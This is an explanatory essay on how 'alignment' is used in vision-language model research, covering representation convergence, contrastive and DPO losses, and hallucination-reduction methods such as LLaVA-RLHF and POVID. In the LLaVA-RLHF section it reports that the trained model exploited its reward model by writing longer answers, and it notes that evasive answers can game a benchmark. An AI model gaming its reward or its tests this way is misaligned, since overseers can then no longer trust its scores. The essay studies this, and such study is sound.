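Researchers have tested the hypothesis several times in 2026, mostly with the same kinds of model, and have reached different conclusions. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that a model's size can inflate its scores. CKA is above zero even for unrelated sets of vectors, and it rises with the number of dimensions in the vectors. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, which gives deeper models more chances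 to score high by luck.

To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the pairing of images and captions and recomputed the highest score. They counted only how far the real score exceeded what shuffling usually produced. Across 204 pairs of models, this correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are converging on which things are near each other, but found little evidence that the overall layout is converging.

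How much that shows depends on what counts as near. With 1,024 images, the ten nearest neighbours make up about 1% of the set and may share only a broad category. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with up to 15 million images. The overlap between the ten nearest neighbours in DINOv2 and in a language model, OpenLLaMA, fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a larger set, each model can find closer neighbours, but the two models tend to find different ones. For a photograph of a car, the vision model might find a car in the same pose, while the language model might find a caption that names the same make.

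Scores were bound to fall somewhat, because a finer comparison is stricter. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged sets, so models of the same kind can agree at this level of detail, while image and text models mostly don't. When Koepke and colleagues kept the number of neighbours at 1% of the set as it grew, the agreement between image and text stayed stable. This suggests that the original finding was real but concerned coarse categories.

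Richer captions don't seem to remove the difference. In a separate test on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, longer captions brought the two kinds of model closer together only up to about 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues also examined 55 language models and found that the most recent ones did not continue the original trend when capability was measured by reasoning benchmarks, though the trend partly continued with benchmarks closer to plain text prediction.

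*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once. Shared neighbours are local and ignore distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores distances. It takes each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and counts the links that the two trees share. This overlap rose with model size much as shared neighbours did. Requiring the distances to match as well necessarily lowered the scores, but it also flattened their rise with model size. On this evidence, models converge on which things are related, locally and globally, and much less on how far apart those things are.

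The newest analysis, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), suggests that these studies disagree largely because their tests differ in strictness. Two models can put every distance in the same order, and so agree on all neighbours and all spanning trees, yet have a low CKA because one stretches the distances unevenly. Shi and colleagues also found weaknesses in two of the earlier arguments. About 88% of the tree links that models shared were links between nearest neighbours, so the global measure mostly repeated the local one. The shuffling correction can also reverse a trend. For the LLaMA language models, it changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, but the trend kept its direction when Shi and colleagues compared layers at a fixed depth. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

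*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, by Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, offers a possible explanation for why models agree more on neighbours than on distances. It proposes that models encode a thing roughly as a sum of its attributes. The Golden Gate Bridge, for instance, is a tourist attraction and a piece of transport infrastructure. Things that share many attributes will be neighbours in any model that works this way, but the distances between them can differ because models can weight the attributes differently.

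It seems fairly well established that separately trained image and text models agree on broad categories, and that this agreement rose with capability, at least for the models of 2024. Whether they are converging on a single representation of the world is unsettled. Even if they are, the hypothesis describes what models represent and doesn't determine how they use it. If a developer froze the image encoder in two copies of a vision-language model, then trained one copy to refuse dangerous requests and the other to fulfil them, the two encoders would still represent every photograph identically.

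### When a closer match helps

Huh and colleagues found that models that agreed more with a vision model also performed better. In *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025) found that this depends on the data. They trained separate encoders of various depths on several datasets and checked whether the better-aligned ones were also more accurate. On AV-MNIST, where the task is to identify a digit from a picture or a recording of someone saying it, the correlations between alignment and accuracy were 0.94 for vision and 0.97 for audio. On MOSEI, where the task is to identify emotions from video, sound and text, they ranged from −0.15 to −0.37.

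Their explanation is that a picture of a seven and the spoken word "seven" largely contain the same information, whereas a person's words can reveal an emotion that their face does not. They tested this on Wikipedia images and captions by deleting characters from the text and replacing pixels with noise, so that each image and its caption shared less information. With 5% of the data altered, language models that aligned more closely with DINOv2 performed better. With 25% altered, some of the less aligned models did better than the more aligned ones.

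A correlation can't show what happens if a developer deliberately increases alignment. Fang and colleagues did this by adding the contrastive loss to the ordinary loss for a task:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{align}}$$

With $\lambda = 0$, each encoder learns the task alone. A larger $\lambda$ pushes the two encoders harder to produce matching vectors. The researchers used artificial data to set how many of the features that determined the right answer appeared in both inputs. When six or eight features were shared, accuracy rose with $\lambda$ and then levelled off. With four shared features, it peaked at a $\lambda$ of about 0.4 to 0.6 and then declined. With two or none, it fell steadily. CKA and shared neighbours rose in all cases, including those where accuracy fell.

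If two vectors have to match, neither can easily hold information that the other lacks. For example, a photograph of a medicine bottle might show that the seal is broken, while the caption gives only the name of the drug. Pushing the photograph's vector towards the caption's could remove the information about the seal, which might be the detail that matters.

Results on real data were milder. In a test of sarcasm detection in television clips, stronger alignment raised the vision encoder's accuracy from 0.54 to 0.62 and the audio encoder's from 0.58 to 0.66. On MOSEI, the text encoder improved as $\lambda$ rose to 0.75, then got slightly worse.

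The AV-MNIST results are the most instructive because both teams used that dataset. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between alignment and the vision encoder's accuracy. When Fang and colleagues forced alignment up, the vision encoder's accuracy fell slightly before partly recovering, while the audio encoder improved a little. These results are compatible because Tjandrasuwita and colleagues compared encoders of different depths, and depth may have improved both alignment and accuracy without either causing the other. So a score that predicts performance well across models can still be a bad training target.

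These experiments used small encoders for classification tasks, so the size of the effects may not carry over to modern vision-language models. Huang and colleagues, for example, improved LLaVA-1.5's benchmark results by narrowing the gap. But the small-encoder experiments do rule out the general claim that a closer match between representations makes a model better, even when "better" means only more accurate.

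### Preference training with an image

Write $I$ for an image, $q$ for a question about it, and $y^+$ and $y^-$ for the preferred and rejected answers. The scoring model in RLHF, or reward model $r$, has the loss

$$L_r = -\log \sigma\big(r(I,q,y^+) - r(I,q,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that the first answer is better. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the other score.

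For the main model, write $\pi_\theta(y \mid I, q)$ for the probability that it gives answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(I,q)}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(I,q,y)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid I,q)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid I,q)\big) \Big]$$

The first term is the average score of the model's own answers. The second is a penalty, scaled by $\beta$, that grows as the model's answers drift from those of the frozen copy. Without the penalty, the model could learn to give strange answers that an imperfect reward model happens to score highly.

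The DPO loss follows from this objective, whose best solution has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid I,q) = \frac{1}{Z(I,q)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid I,q)\, \exp\big(r(I,q,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging this gives the reward in terms of the probabilities:

$$r(I,q,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid I,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid I,q)} + \beta \log Z(I,q)$$

$Z$ is the same for both answers to a question, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Substituting the difference into the reward model's loss, with the model in training in place of $\pi^*$, gives the DPO loss:

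$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid I,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid I,q)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid I,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid I,q)}\right]\right)$$

Each logarithm (a "log-ratio") measures how much more or less probable an answer has become since training began. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the log-ratios are +1 for the preferred answer and −2 for the rejected one. The preferred answer is now about 2.7 times as probable as before, and the rejected one about a seventh as probable. The difference between the log-ratios is 3, and multiplying by $\beta$ gives 0.3. Since $\sigma(0.3)$ is about 0.574, the loss is about 0.55. At the start of training, both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is about 0.69.

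As with the contrastive loss, only the difference matters. Log-ratios of −2 and −5 also give 0.55, even though the preferred answer has become less probable. In that case the model has shifted towards some third answer that nobody has judged.

With two captions, the contrastive loss for one image is $-\log \sigma$ of a difference, like the DPO loss. For image 1 in the earlier example, the difference was 3.0 − 2.0, and $-\log \sigma(1.0)$ is 0.31. Both losses reward a model for ranking the right option above the wrong one, but in contrastive training the model ranks captions by the similarity of vectors, while in DPO it ranks answers by how much their probability has changed.

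### The same formula with different pairs

Nothing in the DPO loss specifies why one answer is better than the other. That depends entirely on the data:

| Image and question | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | What the pair trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A medicine label that reads 200 mg. "What strength are these?" | "200 mg" | "500 mg" | Faithfulness |
| A rifle. "How do I set this up to shoot into a crowd?" | A refusal | Instructions | Value alignment |

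If the log-ratios are +1 and −2 in both rows, both losses are 0.55. The same formula would train the model to misread labels and help with shootings if the preferred and rejected answers were swapped. The RLHF objective works the same way, except that the judgements enter through the reward model.

Many pairs are harder to classify. One of the earlier answers about the painkillers was accurate but recommended a double dose, and another mistook the tablets for vitamins but urged caution. A rater who cares most about accuracy will choose the first, and one who cares most about safety will choose the second, but the training data record only which answer was preferred. The Apertus 1.5 pairs have the same limitation, since they rest on a judge model's scores for four different qualities. To tell which kind of alignment a model's "preference alignment" trained, a reader needs to know what the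 pairs contained and how the raters chose between them.

A model can learn to ignore the image even though it appears in every term of the loss. If every question about shooting a crowd comes with a picture of a rifle, the model can learn to refuse from the words alone. Developers can prevent this by pairing the same question with two images, like the rifle and camera in Wu and colleagues' dataset, and reversing which answer is preferred. A model that ignores the image can then improve on one example only by getting worse on the other, and its average loss can't fall below 0.69.

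Although the contrastive loss has no term for conduct and preference training has none for the distance between representations, each may indirectly affect what the other targets. Contrastive training affects which details of an image are available to later stages. Unless developers freeze the relevant parts, preference training can alter the projector and the layers of the language model, which moves the image and text vectors inside that model. The formulas don't determine how large these effects are or whether they are improvements.

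## Where has preference training been used to repair the match between image and text?

From 2023, researchers applied preference training, already used for chatbots, to models that drew the wrong thing or described objects that weren't in a photograph. They often used "alignment" for both the training method and the match between image and text that they wanted to repair, so the two meanings are especially hard to separate in these papers.

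### Images that fit their prompts

In *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion v1.5, an open image-generating model, to generate about 27,000 images from about 2,700 simple prompts. Each prompt specified a number, a colour, a background or a combination, such as two green dogs on a table. Two people marked whether each image matched its prompt. They marked 70% of the images as good when the prompt specified only a colour, but 34% when it specified only a number.

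The researchers trained a reward model to predict these marks from CLIP's vectors for the image and the prompt. They then trained the image generator while keeping its text encoder frozen. Write $x$ for an image, $z$ for a prompt, $r$ for the predicted mark and $p$ for the generator's probability. The loss was

$$L = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\big[r(x,z)\log p(x \mid z)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{original}}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big]$$

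The first term makes well-matched images more probable, weighting each image by its score, so one that scores 0.9 counts nine times as much as one that scores 0.1. The second term continues the ordinary training on captioned web images, which helps keep the results realistic.

Nine raters then compared the new model with the original on each of 120 prompts. In half of the comparisons, at least seven of them judged the new model's images a better match for the prompt. The new model did slightly worse on image quality, where raters favoured the original 15% to 10%.

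This paper uses "alignment" in more than one sense. It cites RLHF's success in aligning language models with human intent, then adopts the idea to improve "image-text alignment", which here means prompt adherence. It also describes the reward model as "better aligned with human assessments of alignment" than CLIP's similarity score. But the claim and the evidence concern the same property, since both the labellers and the final raters judged whether images matched their prompts.

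The paper also gives a reason to keep prompt adherence separate from cross-modal alignment. The reward model predicted people's choices more accurately than the cosine similarity of CLIP's vectors did, although those vectors were its only input. The vectors therefore contained information about the match that their similarity didn't capture. In another test, Lee and colleagues produced 16 images per prompt with the original generator and kept the four that the reward model scored highest. At least seven of the nine raters preferred these to four random images in 46% of comparisons. Selecting images this way gave nearly as large a gain as training, without changing any representation in the generator.

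Later researchers adapted DPO to image generators. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes Diffusion-DPO, which trains directly on pairs of images, and reports that such training can be unstable and the labels expensive. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that this family of methods makes images match their prompts more closely and reduces "undesirable or biased content". These are separate achievements, since a violent image can match a violent prompt.

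### LLaVA-RLHF

In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023), Sun, Shen and colleagues applied RLHF to LLaVA and believed they were the first to do so with a model of this kind. They thought LLaVA hallucinated because of "misalignment between two modalities", caused by a shortage of data. LLaVA had learned from far fewer examples than the more than 100 million used to train some text-only models.

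The paper's method section introduces RLHF as a strategy for aligning language models with human values, and its abstract describes adapting RLHF to "vision-language alignment". The two problems are quite different, though the shared word makes the step between them look small. The fit between a model's image vectors and its language model is internal to the model, while RLHF trains on judgements of the model's answers.

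Sun and colleagues first gave LLaVA additional ordinary training, using about 122,000 examples converted from existing human-written questions, answers and captions. They then had the model produce alternative answers in 10,000 conversations and paid crowdworkers about $3,000 to choose between the answers.

The instructions told workers to put honesty first. If only one answer contained a hallucination, they should pick the other. If both did, they should pick the one that hallucinated less. They should choose the more helpful answer only if neither hallucinated. For a photograph of a medicine label, a curt but correct "200 mg" should therefore beat a friendly paragraph that gives the dose as 500 mg. The instructions mentioned harm only once, where they defined a helpful answer as one that attempts the task provided it isn't harmful.

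The workers considered honesty and helpfulness separately, but the researchers trained a single reward model on the results and left a separate honesty model for future work. The score therefore combines faithfulness with helpfulness, and a high score could be due to either.

The reward model also sometimes missed hallucinations, because it started as a copy of the model it was going to judge and shared some of that model's trouble with images. The main model learned to exploit this by writing longer answers. To prevent that, Sun and colleagues developed Fact-RLHF, which gives the reward model extra text about each image, such as five human-written captions. It also penalises length and wrong answers to questions with a known answer.

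### What LLaVA-RLHF improved

Sun and colleagues built MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions about photographs, to test for hallucination. It covers eight kinds of question and 12 kinds of object. Some questions are about an object's colour or the number of objects. Others are about something that isn't there, such as the gender of the rider of a parked motorcycle. They chose questions that made the original 13-billion-parameter LLaVA hallucinate. GPT-4 marks each answer from zero to six. The version they used couldn't process images, so it compared the answer with a human-written one and a list of what the photograph contained. In a check on two models, its judgements of whether an answer contained a hallucination matched people's 94% of the time.

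They also used POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, and LLaVA-Bench, which compares a model's answers with those of text-only GPT-4. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Training | MMHal-Bench | POPE | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA | 1.3 | 76.0 | 81.0 |
| With the human-written data | 1.8 | 82.7 | 86.3 |
| With ordinary RLHF as well | 1.8 | 82.7 | 93.4 |
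| With Fact-RLHF instead | 2.1 | 81.5 | 94.1 |

The MMHal-Bench score rose by about 60% over the whole process, but more than half of that gain came from the additional human-written data, before any preference training. Ordinary RLHF raised the score on LLaVA-Bench but did not change the scores on the two hallucination tests. Fact-RLHF added 0.3 on MMHal-Bench and lost about a point on POPE. MMHal-Bench has only 96 questions, so I'd be cautious about reading much into a difference of 0.3. The researchers also warn that short or evasive answers can score well.

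One of the paper's examples of reduced hallucination uses a picture of a parked motorcycle. The original model answers that the rider is a woman. LLaVA-RLHF answers that the picture shows only a parked motorcycle, that the rider could be of any gender, and that it is important to avoid assumptions based on appearance. This answer is better, but it doesn't explicitly say that there is no rider. A judge could prefer it for describing the picture more accurately or for avoiding assumptions about gender.

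The results section merges the two meanings most clearly. Sun and colleagues report "a significant improvement in aligning with human values" and cite the MMHal-Bench scores in the next sentence. That benchmark tests whether answers are true to a photograph, not whether a model refuses to help with harm. They also did not measure the match between image and text representations, although they had diagnosed a mismatch there.

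### POVID

*Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a method called POVID, makes the connection more explicit. Developers train the image encoder and the language model separately, then join them. Zhou, Cui and colleagues argue that if the joining is imperfect, the combined model may hallucinate even though the encoder captures the image well and the language model is accurate. They therefore "frame the hallucination problem as an alignment issue" and treat it with DPO.

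In earlier preference data, both answers to a question could be wrong, and training a model to prefer the less bad one might teach it little about the picture. Zhou and colleagues instead took 17,000 existing questions and answers from LLaVA's training data and treated the original answers as correct. They produced the rejected answers in two ways.

First, they asked GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could process images, to add plausible mistakes. It could add an object that often appears in similar scenes, change a colour, or alter how things were related. One original caption describes two men in a small boat with a television, and the false version adds fishing poles. GPT-4V could also change the reasoning behind an answer, for example by placing a person beside a snowy field instead of a lake.

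Second, they added random noise to the image during training and recorded which words the model favoured. With less visual information, the model relied more on learned word patterns. After "there are a knife and", it favoured "fork" over the correct "plate", presumably because knives and forks often appear together. Too much noise spoiled the method, because the model began to favour the word "pixel". The rejected answers came from the model as it was being trained, so they changed as its mistakes changed.

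Zhou and colleagues tested the result with POPE, MMHal-Bench and CHAIR, which compares the objects mentioned in a caption with those in the picture. CHAIR's two scores are CHAIR$_S$, the percentage of captions that mention at least one absent object, and CHAIR$_i$, the percentage of mentioned objects that are absent. For example, if one caption mentions four objects that are all present and another mentions five present objects and an absent dog, CHAIR$_S$ is 50% and CHAIR$_i$ is 10%.

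POVID improved LLaVA-1.5 on all of these tests, but later tests by other researchers found much less improvement:

| Test | Zhou and colleagues | Later tests |
|---|---|---|
| CHAIR$_S$ (lower is better) | 66.8 → 31.8 | 53.6 → 48.1 |
| CHAIR$_i$ (lower is better) | 12.7 → 5.4 | 25.2 → 24.4 |
| POPE (higher is better) | 85.9 → 86.9 | 88.1 → 88.2, 87.2 → 87.2, 85.1 → 85.1 |
| MMHal-Bench (higher is better) | 2.42 → 2.69 | 2.11 → 2.08 |

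The later POPE scores, for three versions of the test, come from *RE-ALIGN* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which ran POVID's public model. Huaxiu Yao was an author of both papers, so the test was unlikely to be biased against POVID. The other later scores come from a comparison in *mDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), compiled from other researchers' work. The baselines differ because the tests used different prompts and settings, so only the changes from baseline are worth comparing. These changes suggest that POVID makes captions mention fewer absent objects, though by an uncertain amount. There is little sign that it helps with direct questions about the image.

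### Did the model use the picture?

Wang and colleagues trained Bunny, a small vision-language model, with DPO on 10,000 preference pairs about images, then repeated the training with every image removed. On MMHal-Bench, the model trained without images did about as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better.

A model can improve through preference training without comparing its answers with the image, because the words alone contain clues about which answers are preferred. If rejected answers tend to be too specific, for example, the model can learn to be vaguer. So a better score after preference training doesn't show that image and text now match better inside the model, since it may just be guessing more carefully.

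Wang and colleagues responded by adding preferences between images. They kept the question $q$ and the good answer $y^+$ fixed, and compared the original image $I^+$ with a damaged copy $I^-$ from which they had cropped up to 20%:

$$L_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid I^+,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid I^+,q)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid I^-,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid I^-,q)}\right]\right)$$

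This is the DPO loss with the image varied instead of the answer, so the model can lower it only by making the answer depend more on what the image shows.

Ordinary DPO raised Bunny's score on MMHal-Bench from 2.11 to 2.28, while the full mDPO method raised it to 2.96. On questions about things that weren't in the picture, the scores were 0.83 for the original model, 1.50 with DPO and 4.17 with mDPO. mDPO also included a term that stops the good answer from becoming less probable, but removing the image preferences hurt performance more than removing that term.

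Part of the improvement may come from describing less of each picture. On AMBER, another hallucination test, mDPO reduced the share of Bunny's answers with a hallucination from 64.9% to 37.7%, while the share of real objects that the model mentioned fell much less, from 75.6% to 67.4%.

Several later methods also compare images. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that preferences between answers cannot guarantee that a model interprets the image accurately. Xing and colleagues replaced the cropped copy with a different but similar photograph retrieved from the training set, and also used that photograph to produce the false answer. An advanced model blanked out details of a correct description, then filled the gaps based on the similar photograph. On one version of POPE, ordinary DPO with these answers raised LLaVA-1.6's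 score from 88.83 to 88.93, and adding the preference between images raised it to 90.55.

DPO is still a standard way to reduce hallucination, and *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) calls DPO-based approaches a dominant paradigm. *DA-DPO* (2026) reports that preference training reduces hallucination but harms general abilities. Its method accounts for the difficulty of each preference pair, which limited the harm on most tests. For LLaVA-1.5, it also reduced the share of AMBER answers with a hallucination to 28.0%, compared with 35.7% for ordinary DPO.

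### Looking inside the model

If a mismatch between image and text representations causes hallucination, and preference training repairs that mismatch, researchers should be able to observe the repair, but few have looked for it.

Zhou and colleagues examined attention, the weight that a model gives to each part of its input as it generates each word. In the two cases they illustrate, the original LLaVA-1.5 gave a lot of weight to the text, and POVID gave more to the image. They took this as a sign of "strong alignment between image and text modalities". Two cases can't show what happens on average. High attention to an image also doesn't show that the model encodes it well.

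Preference training does not always make a model rely more on images. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) tested which source a model followed when an image and a text conflicted. When the image came first, the model favoured the text by a normalised gap of 69%. When the text came first, it favoured the image by 68%. After DPO on 1,834 pairs, the model depended considerably more on text in the image-first order, where the gap grew to 88%. In the text-first order, the gap in favour of the image shrank only to 66%.

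In *CHiP*, Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (2025) examined the representations directly. They paired each of 150 photographs with a correct and a false description, fed the images and descriptions separately into LLaVA-1.6, and recorded the language model's vector for the last token of each. They then reduced the dimensions of these vectors to plot them. Images and texts formed separate groups in the original model and remained separate after ordinary DPO. Adding preferences between images moved the photographs closer to their correct descriptions, and the full method, which also includes preferences about individual phrases and words, moved them closer still.

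Ordinary DPO had nevertheless reduced the share of answers with a hallucination on AMBER from 48.6% to 38.9%, though the share rose slightly on MMHal-Bench, from 42.7% to 43.8%. So faithfulness can improve, at least on one test, while the gap between image and text remains visible.

The full method reduced the AMBER figure to 24.5%, which fits the theory that a closer match means fewer hallucinations, but the method changed several things at once. On a test of object hallucination, ordinary DPO left errors in 11.0% of answers. Adding only the image preferences reduced that to 9.8%, and adding only the preferences about phrases and words reduced it to 9.2%, so the finer text preferences helped at least as much as the part designed to connect images with text. The evidence about representations is a plot of 150 examples without a numerical score, and the paper is inconsistent about it. According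 to the abstract, ordinary DPO struggles to separate true descriptions from false ones, but according to the later analysis, it can separate them.

Song, Yun and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence, in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, that training on answers can change how a model encodes images. They further trained copies of the same models on 20,000 examples, using either DPO or ordinary training on the preferred answers alone. They then detached the image encoders and compared each with five language models, using the shared-neighbour measure from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. The encoders from DPO matched the language models better and were nearly two percentage points more accurate at classifying ordinary photographs.

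Song and colleagues suggest that contrasting two answers focuses training on the details that differ, such as whether the curtains are floral or white. This makes it plausible that preference training could repair a poor match between image and text. But their experiment compares two kinds of further training, and their measure doesn't show how either changed the match from its starting point. DPO also had more information, because it used the rejected answers. They weren't studying hallucination, so they don't show that the closer match made answers more faithful.

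A direct test would change only the match between image and text representations and measure whether hallucination changed. The closest result is from Huang and colleagues, who raised LLaVA-1.5's average benchmark score by narrowing its modality gap. This supports the theory a little, but the average doesn't measure hallucination separately.

### Is hallucination a kind of misalignment?

LLaVA-RLHF and POVID can be accused of conflating the two meanings of "alignment" because they diagnosed a problem in the representations, then trained and scored the answers. A reasonable defence is that a poor match between image and text could well cause hallucination, so a repair can be judged by whether hallucination decreases. The internal mechanism may not matter to someone who only wants fewer invented objects in captions.

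This defends POVID's method better than it defends the explanation of why the method works. Zhou and colleagues repeatedly attribute POVID's better scores to "improved modality alignment". In other words, they infer that the model's representations of images and text must correspond better because its captions mention fewer absent objects. The experiment without images shows why that doesn't follow. The attention maps are meant to connect the captions to the representations, but two examples are too few. I think the charge against the explanation is fair, but it doesn't apply to the claim that POVID reduces hallucination.

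For LLaVA-RLHF, the more serious question is about human values. People value the truth, and a model that invents a dose on a medicine label has failed its user in an important way. On this view, testing whether the text is faithful to the image is a way of testing whether the model is aligned with human values, so the paper does not conflate the two meanings of "alignment".

But MMHal-Bench tests only one value, truthfulness, and doesn't penalise an accurate answer for helping someone do harm. It is fair to conclude from the scores that LLaVA-RLHF became somewhat more truthful about photographs, which people value. Saying that it became "better aligned with human values" suggests much more, and a reader who hasn't seen the 96 questions can't tell how narrow the evidence is.

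In the older sense of alignment, which concerns a system's aims, misreading a blurred label is only a lack of ability. But not all hallucinations are only a lack of ability. When a model miscounted the legs in the edited ostrich picture and similar ones, a probe could often recover the right number.

Sun and colleagues offer an explanation that fits such cases better than their main diagnosis does. The people or models that write training answers don't know what the model can make out in an image. If a label is too blurred for the model but the training answer says "200 mg", the training rewards the model for stating something it cannot see. Over many examples, it learns to guess confidently. The fault is then in the objective, which rewards answers that sound as if the model can see the picture. OpenAI made a very similar complaint about GPT-3's objective. Preference training might help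 because raters can reward a model for expressing uncertainty.

Some hallucinations may therefore be misalignment in a fairly strict sense, with a cause unrelated to the distance between vectors. Others may come from a poor match between image and text, or from an encoder that never captured the detail. Preference training could reduce all three kinds of error or merely make the model more cautious, and a score on MMHal-Bench or CHAIR doesn't distinguish between these outcomes.

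Reviews of the field tend to blur these distinctions. *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models by Deep Reinforcement Learning and Direct Preference Optimization* (Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins, 2025) describes preference learning as a way to align models with "human preferences and values", but its tables list hallucination reduction as the only task for LLaVA-RLHF and the first task for POVID. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* describes the same kind of training as optimising the alignment between answers and images. Depending on which review they read, readers might expect these models to have learned something about harmful requests or to show a measured change in how well their answers match images.

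## Which authors keep the meanings apart, and how?

Some reviews separate the meanings of "alignment", either with definitions or with separate names for the stages of training. But they don't all divide the meanings in the same way, and the same label can mean different things in different surveys.

### Representation and behaviour

Shu and colleagues define two kinds of alignment for vision-language models. *Representational alignment* is how closely the model's vector for an image, $v$, corresponds to its vector for the matching description, $t$, according to a similarity measure $d(v,t)$. *Behavioral alignment* is the model's ability to give accurate, factual and consistent answers about an image. The first is cross-modal alignment and the second is faithfulness.

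Researchers who separate the two meanings can test how they are related. For example, Shu and colleagues think that strong representational alignment "typically supports" better answers, which researchers could check by measuring both the alignment and the quality of the answers.

Neither definition mentions values. A model that correctly identified a rifle and gave accurate instructions for firing it into a crowd would count as behaviorally aligned. Human preferences come up only as a way to train models to make fewer errors about images.

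Shu and colleagues also replace the word "hallucination" with "misalignment". For a picture of a green apple on a table, a model might miss the apple (object misalignment), call it red (attribute misalignment) or say it is floating (relation misalignment). They think the new word better describes how such errors emerge between visual and language representations. But this means the word implies a cause, which isn't always the right one. In one of their own examples, the image encoder correctly detects that a tomato is green, but the language model calls it red because it learned from texts about ripe tomatoes. They also accept that errors can arise during generation "even with well-aligned underlying representations". Elsewhere, they describe hallucination as one possible consequence of misalignment, which would make the two different things.

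Muttenthaler and colleagues use "behavioral alignment" to mean how closely one system's outputs match another's, usually a person's, and treat value alignment separately. Researchers often test for value alignment by examining behaviour, but good behaviour in a test doesn't guarantee good behaviour later.

They count RLHF as behavioural alignment because it pushes outputs towards what people prefer. But the answers people prefer may differ from the ones they would give. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that training a language model on human preferences can make its behaviour less like a person's, even if people supplied both the preferences and the answers.

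Different answers about the same image can each be "behaviorally aligned" in some sense. For example, a model might be shown an optical illusion in which two equal lines appear to have different lengths. "They are equal" is faithful to the image, while "The top one is longer" matches what most people would say at first glance. A user might prefer a third answer that explains the illusion.

### Alignment as a stage of training

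Fu, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Large Language Models for Text-rich Image Understanding*, review models that read documents, charts and signs. They divide training into three stages:

- **Modality alignment** teaches the model to transcribe pages, locate text and convert charts into tables.
- **Instruction alignment** trains it on questions and answers, such as how much higher the red bar in a chart is than the yellow one.
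- **Preference alignment** is meant to make its outputs "more consistent with human values and expectations".

These names would prevent confusion when a developer reports skipping "the alignment stage", but they are less informative about what the model learned. The review's main example of preference alignment is a method for improving reasoning about images, and its evidence is a better score on a test of reading text. Of the more than 50 models the review compares, only one is marked as having had preference alignment. That model averaged 82.8 on four tests of documents, charts and text in photographs, while a model with the same encoder and language model but no preference alignment averaged 83.6. None of the four tests concerns values in the usual sense. The second stage is also supposed to help achieve "human-aligned intelligence", which here means better reasoning, coping with differently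 worded questions and handling new tasks.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference*, use stricter names for the stages: pre-training, instruction tuning and alignment with human preference. Only the last name includes "alignment", but they still say the purpose of pre-training is to "align the feature spaces" of images and other inputs with that of the language model.

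They say that the original purpose of alignment in these models was to reduce hallucination, but they also use the term for work on conversation, reasoning, video, audio, medicine, mathematics, robotics, safety and agents. Of the 19 public datasets they list, nine are for hallucination alone, and only one covers safety, along with hallucination, mathematics, video and conversation.

The title also uses "human preference" loosely. People annotated only four of the 19 datasets, and most of the others relied on models. For one dataset of 750,000 pairs, the developers decided which answer was better using CLIP's scores, which measure how well text matches an image, instead of human judgement. The survey's evaluation section is easier to follow because it has separate headings for hallucination, safety, conversation and human preference.

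*Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes such data more candidly, as teaching models what to prefer under "human, factual, safety, and task-specific criteria". By contrast, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) open *PEA-DPO* by saying that it is crucial to align these models with human values, but then turn to the narrower problem that standard DPO uses the image only as context for the answer and does not include preferences about the image itself.

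### "Multimodal alignment" and Re-Align

Adding "multimodal" to "alignment" doesn't make clear which meaning is intended. Baltrušaitis and colleagues use "multimodal alignment" for "relationships and correspondences between sub-components". Researchers often call this grounding when the sub-components are a caption's words and areas of an image. Liang writes of "multimodal alignment between connected elements" and includes continuous streams of data such as speech.

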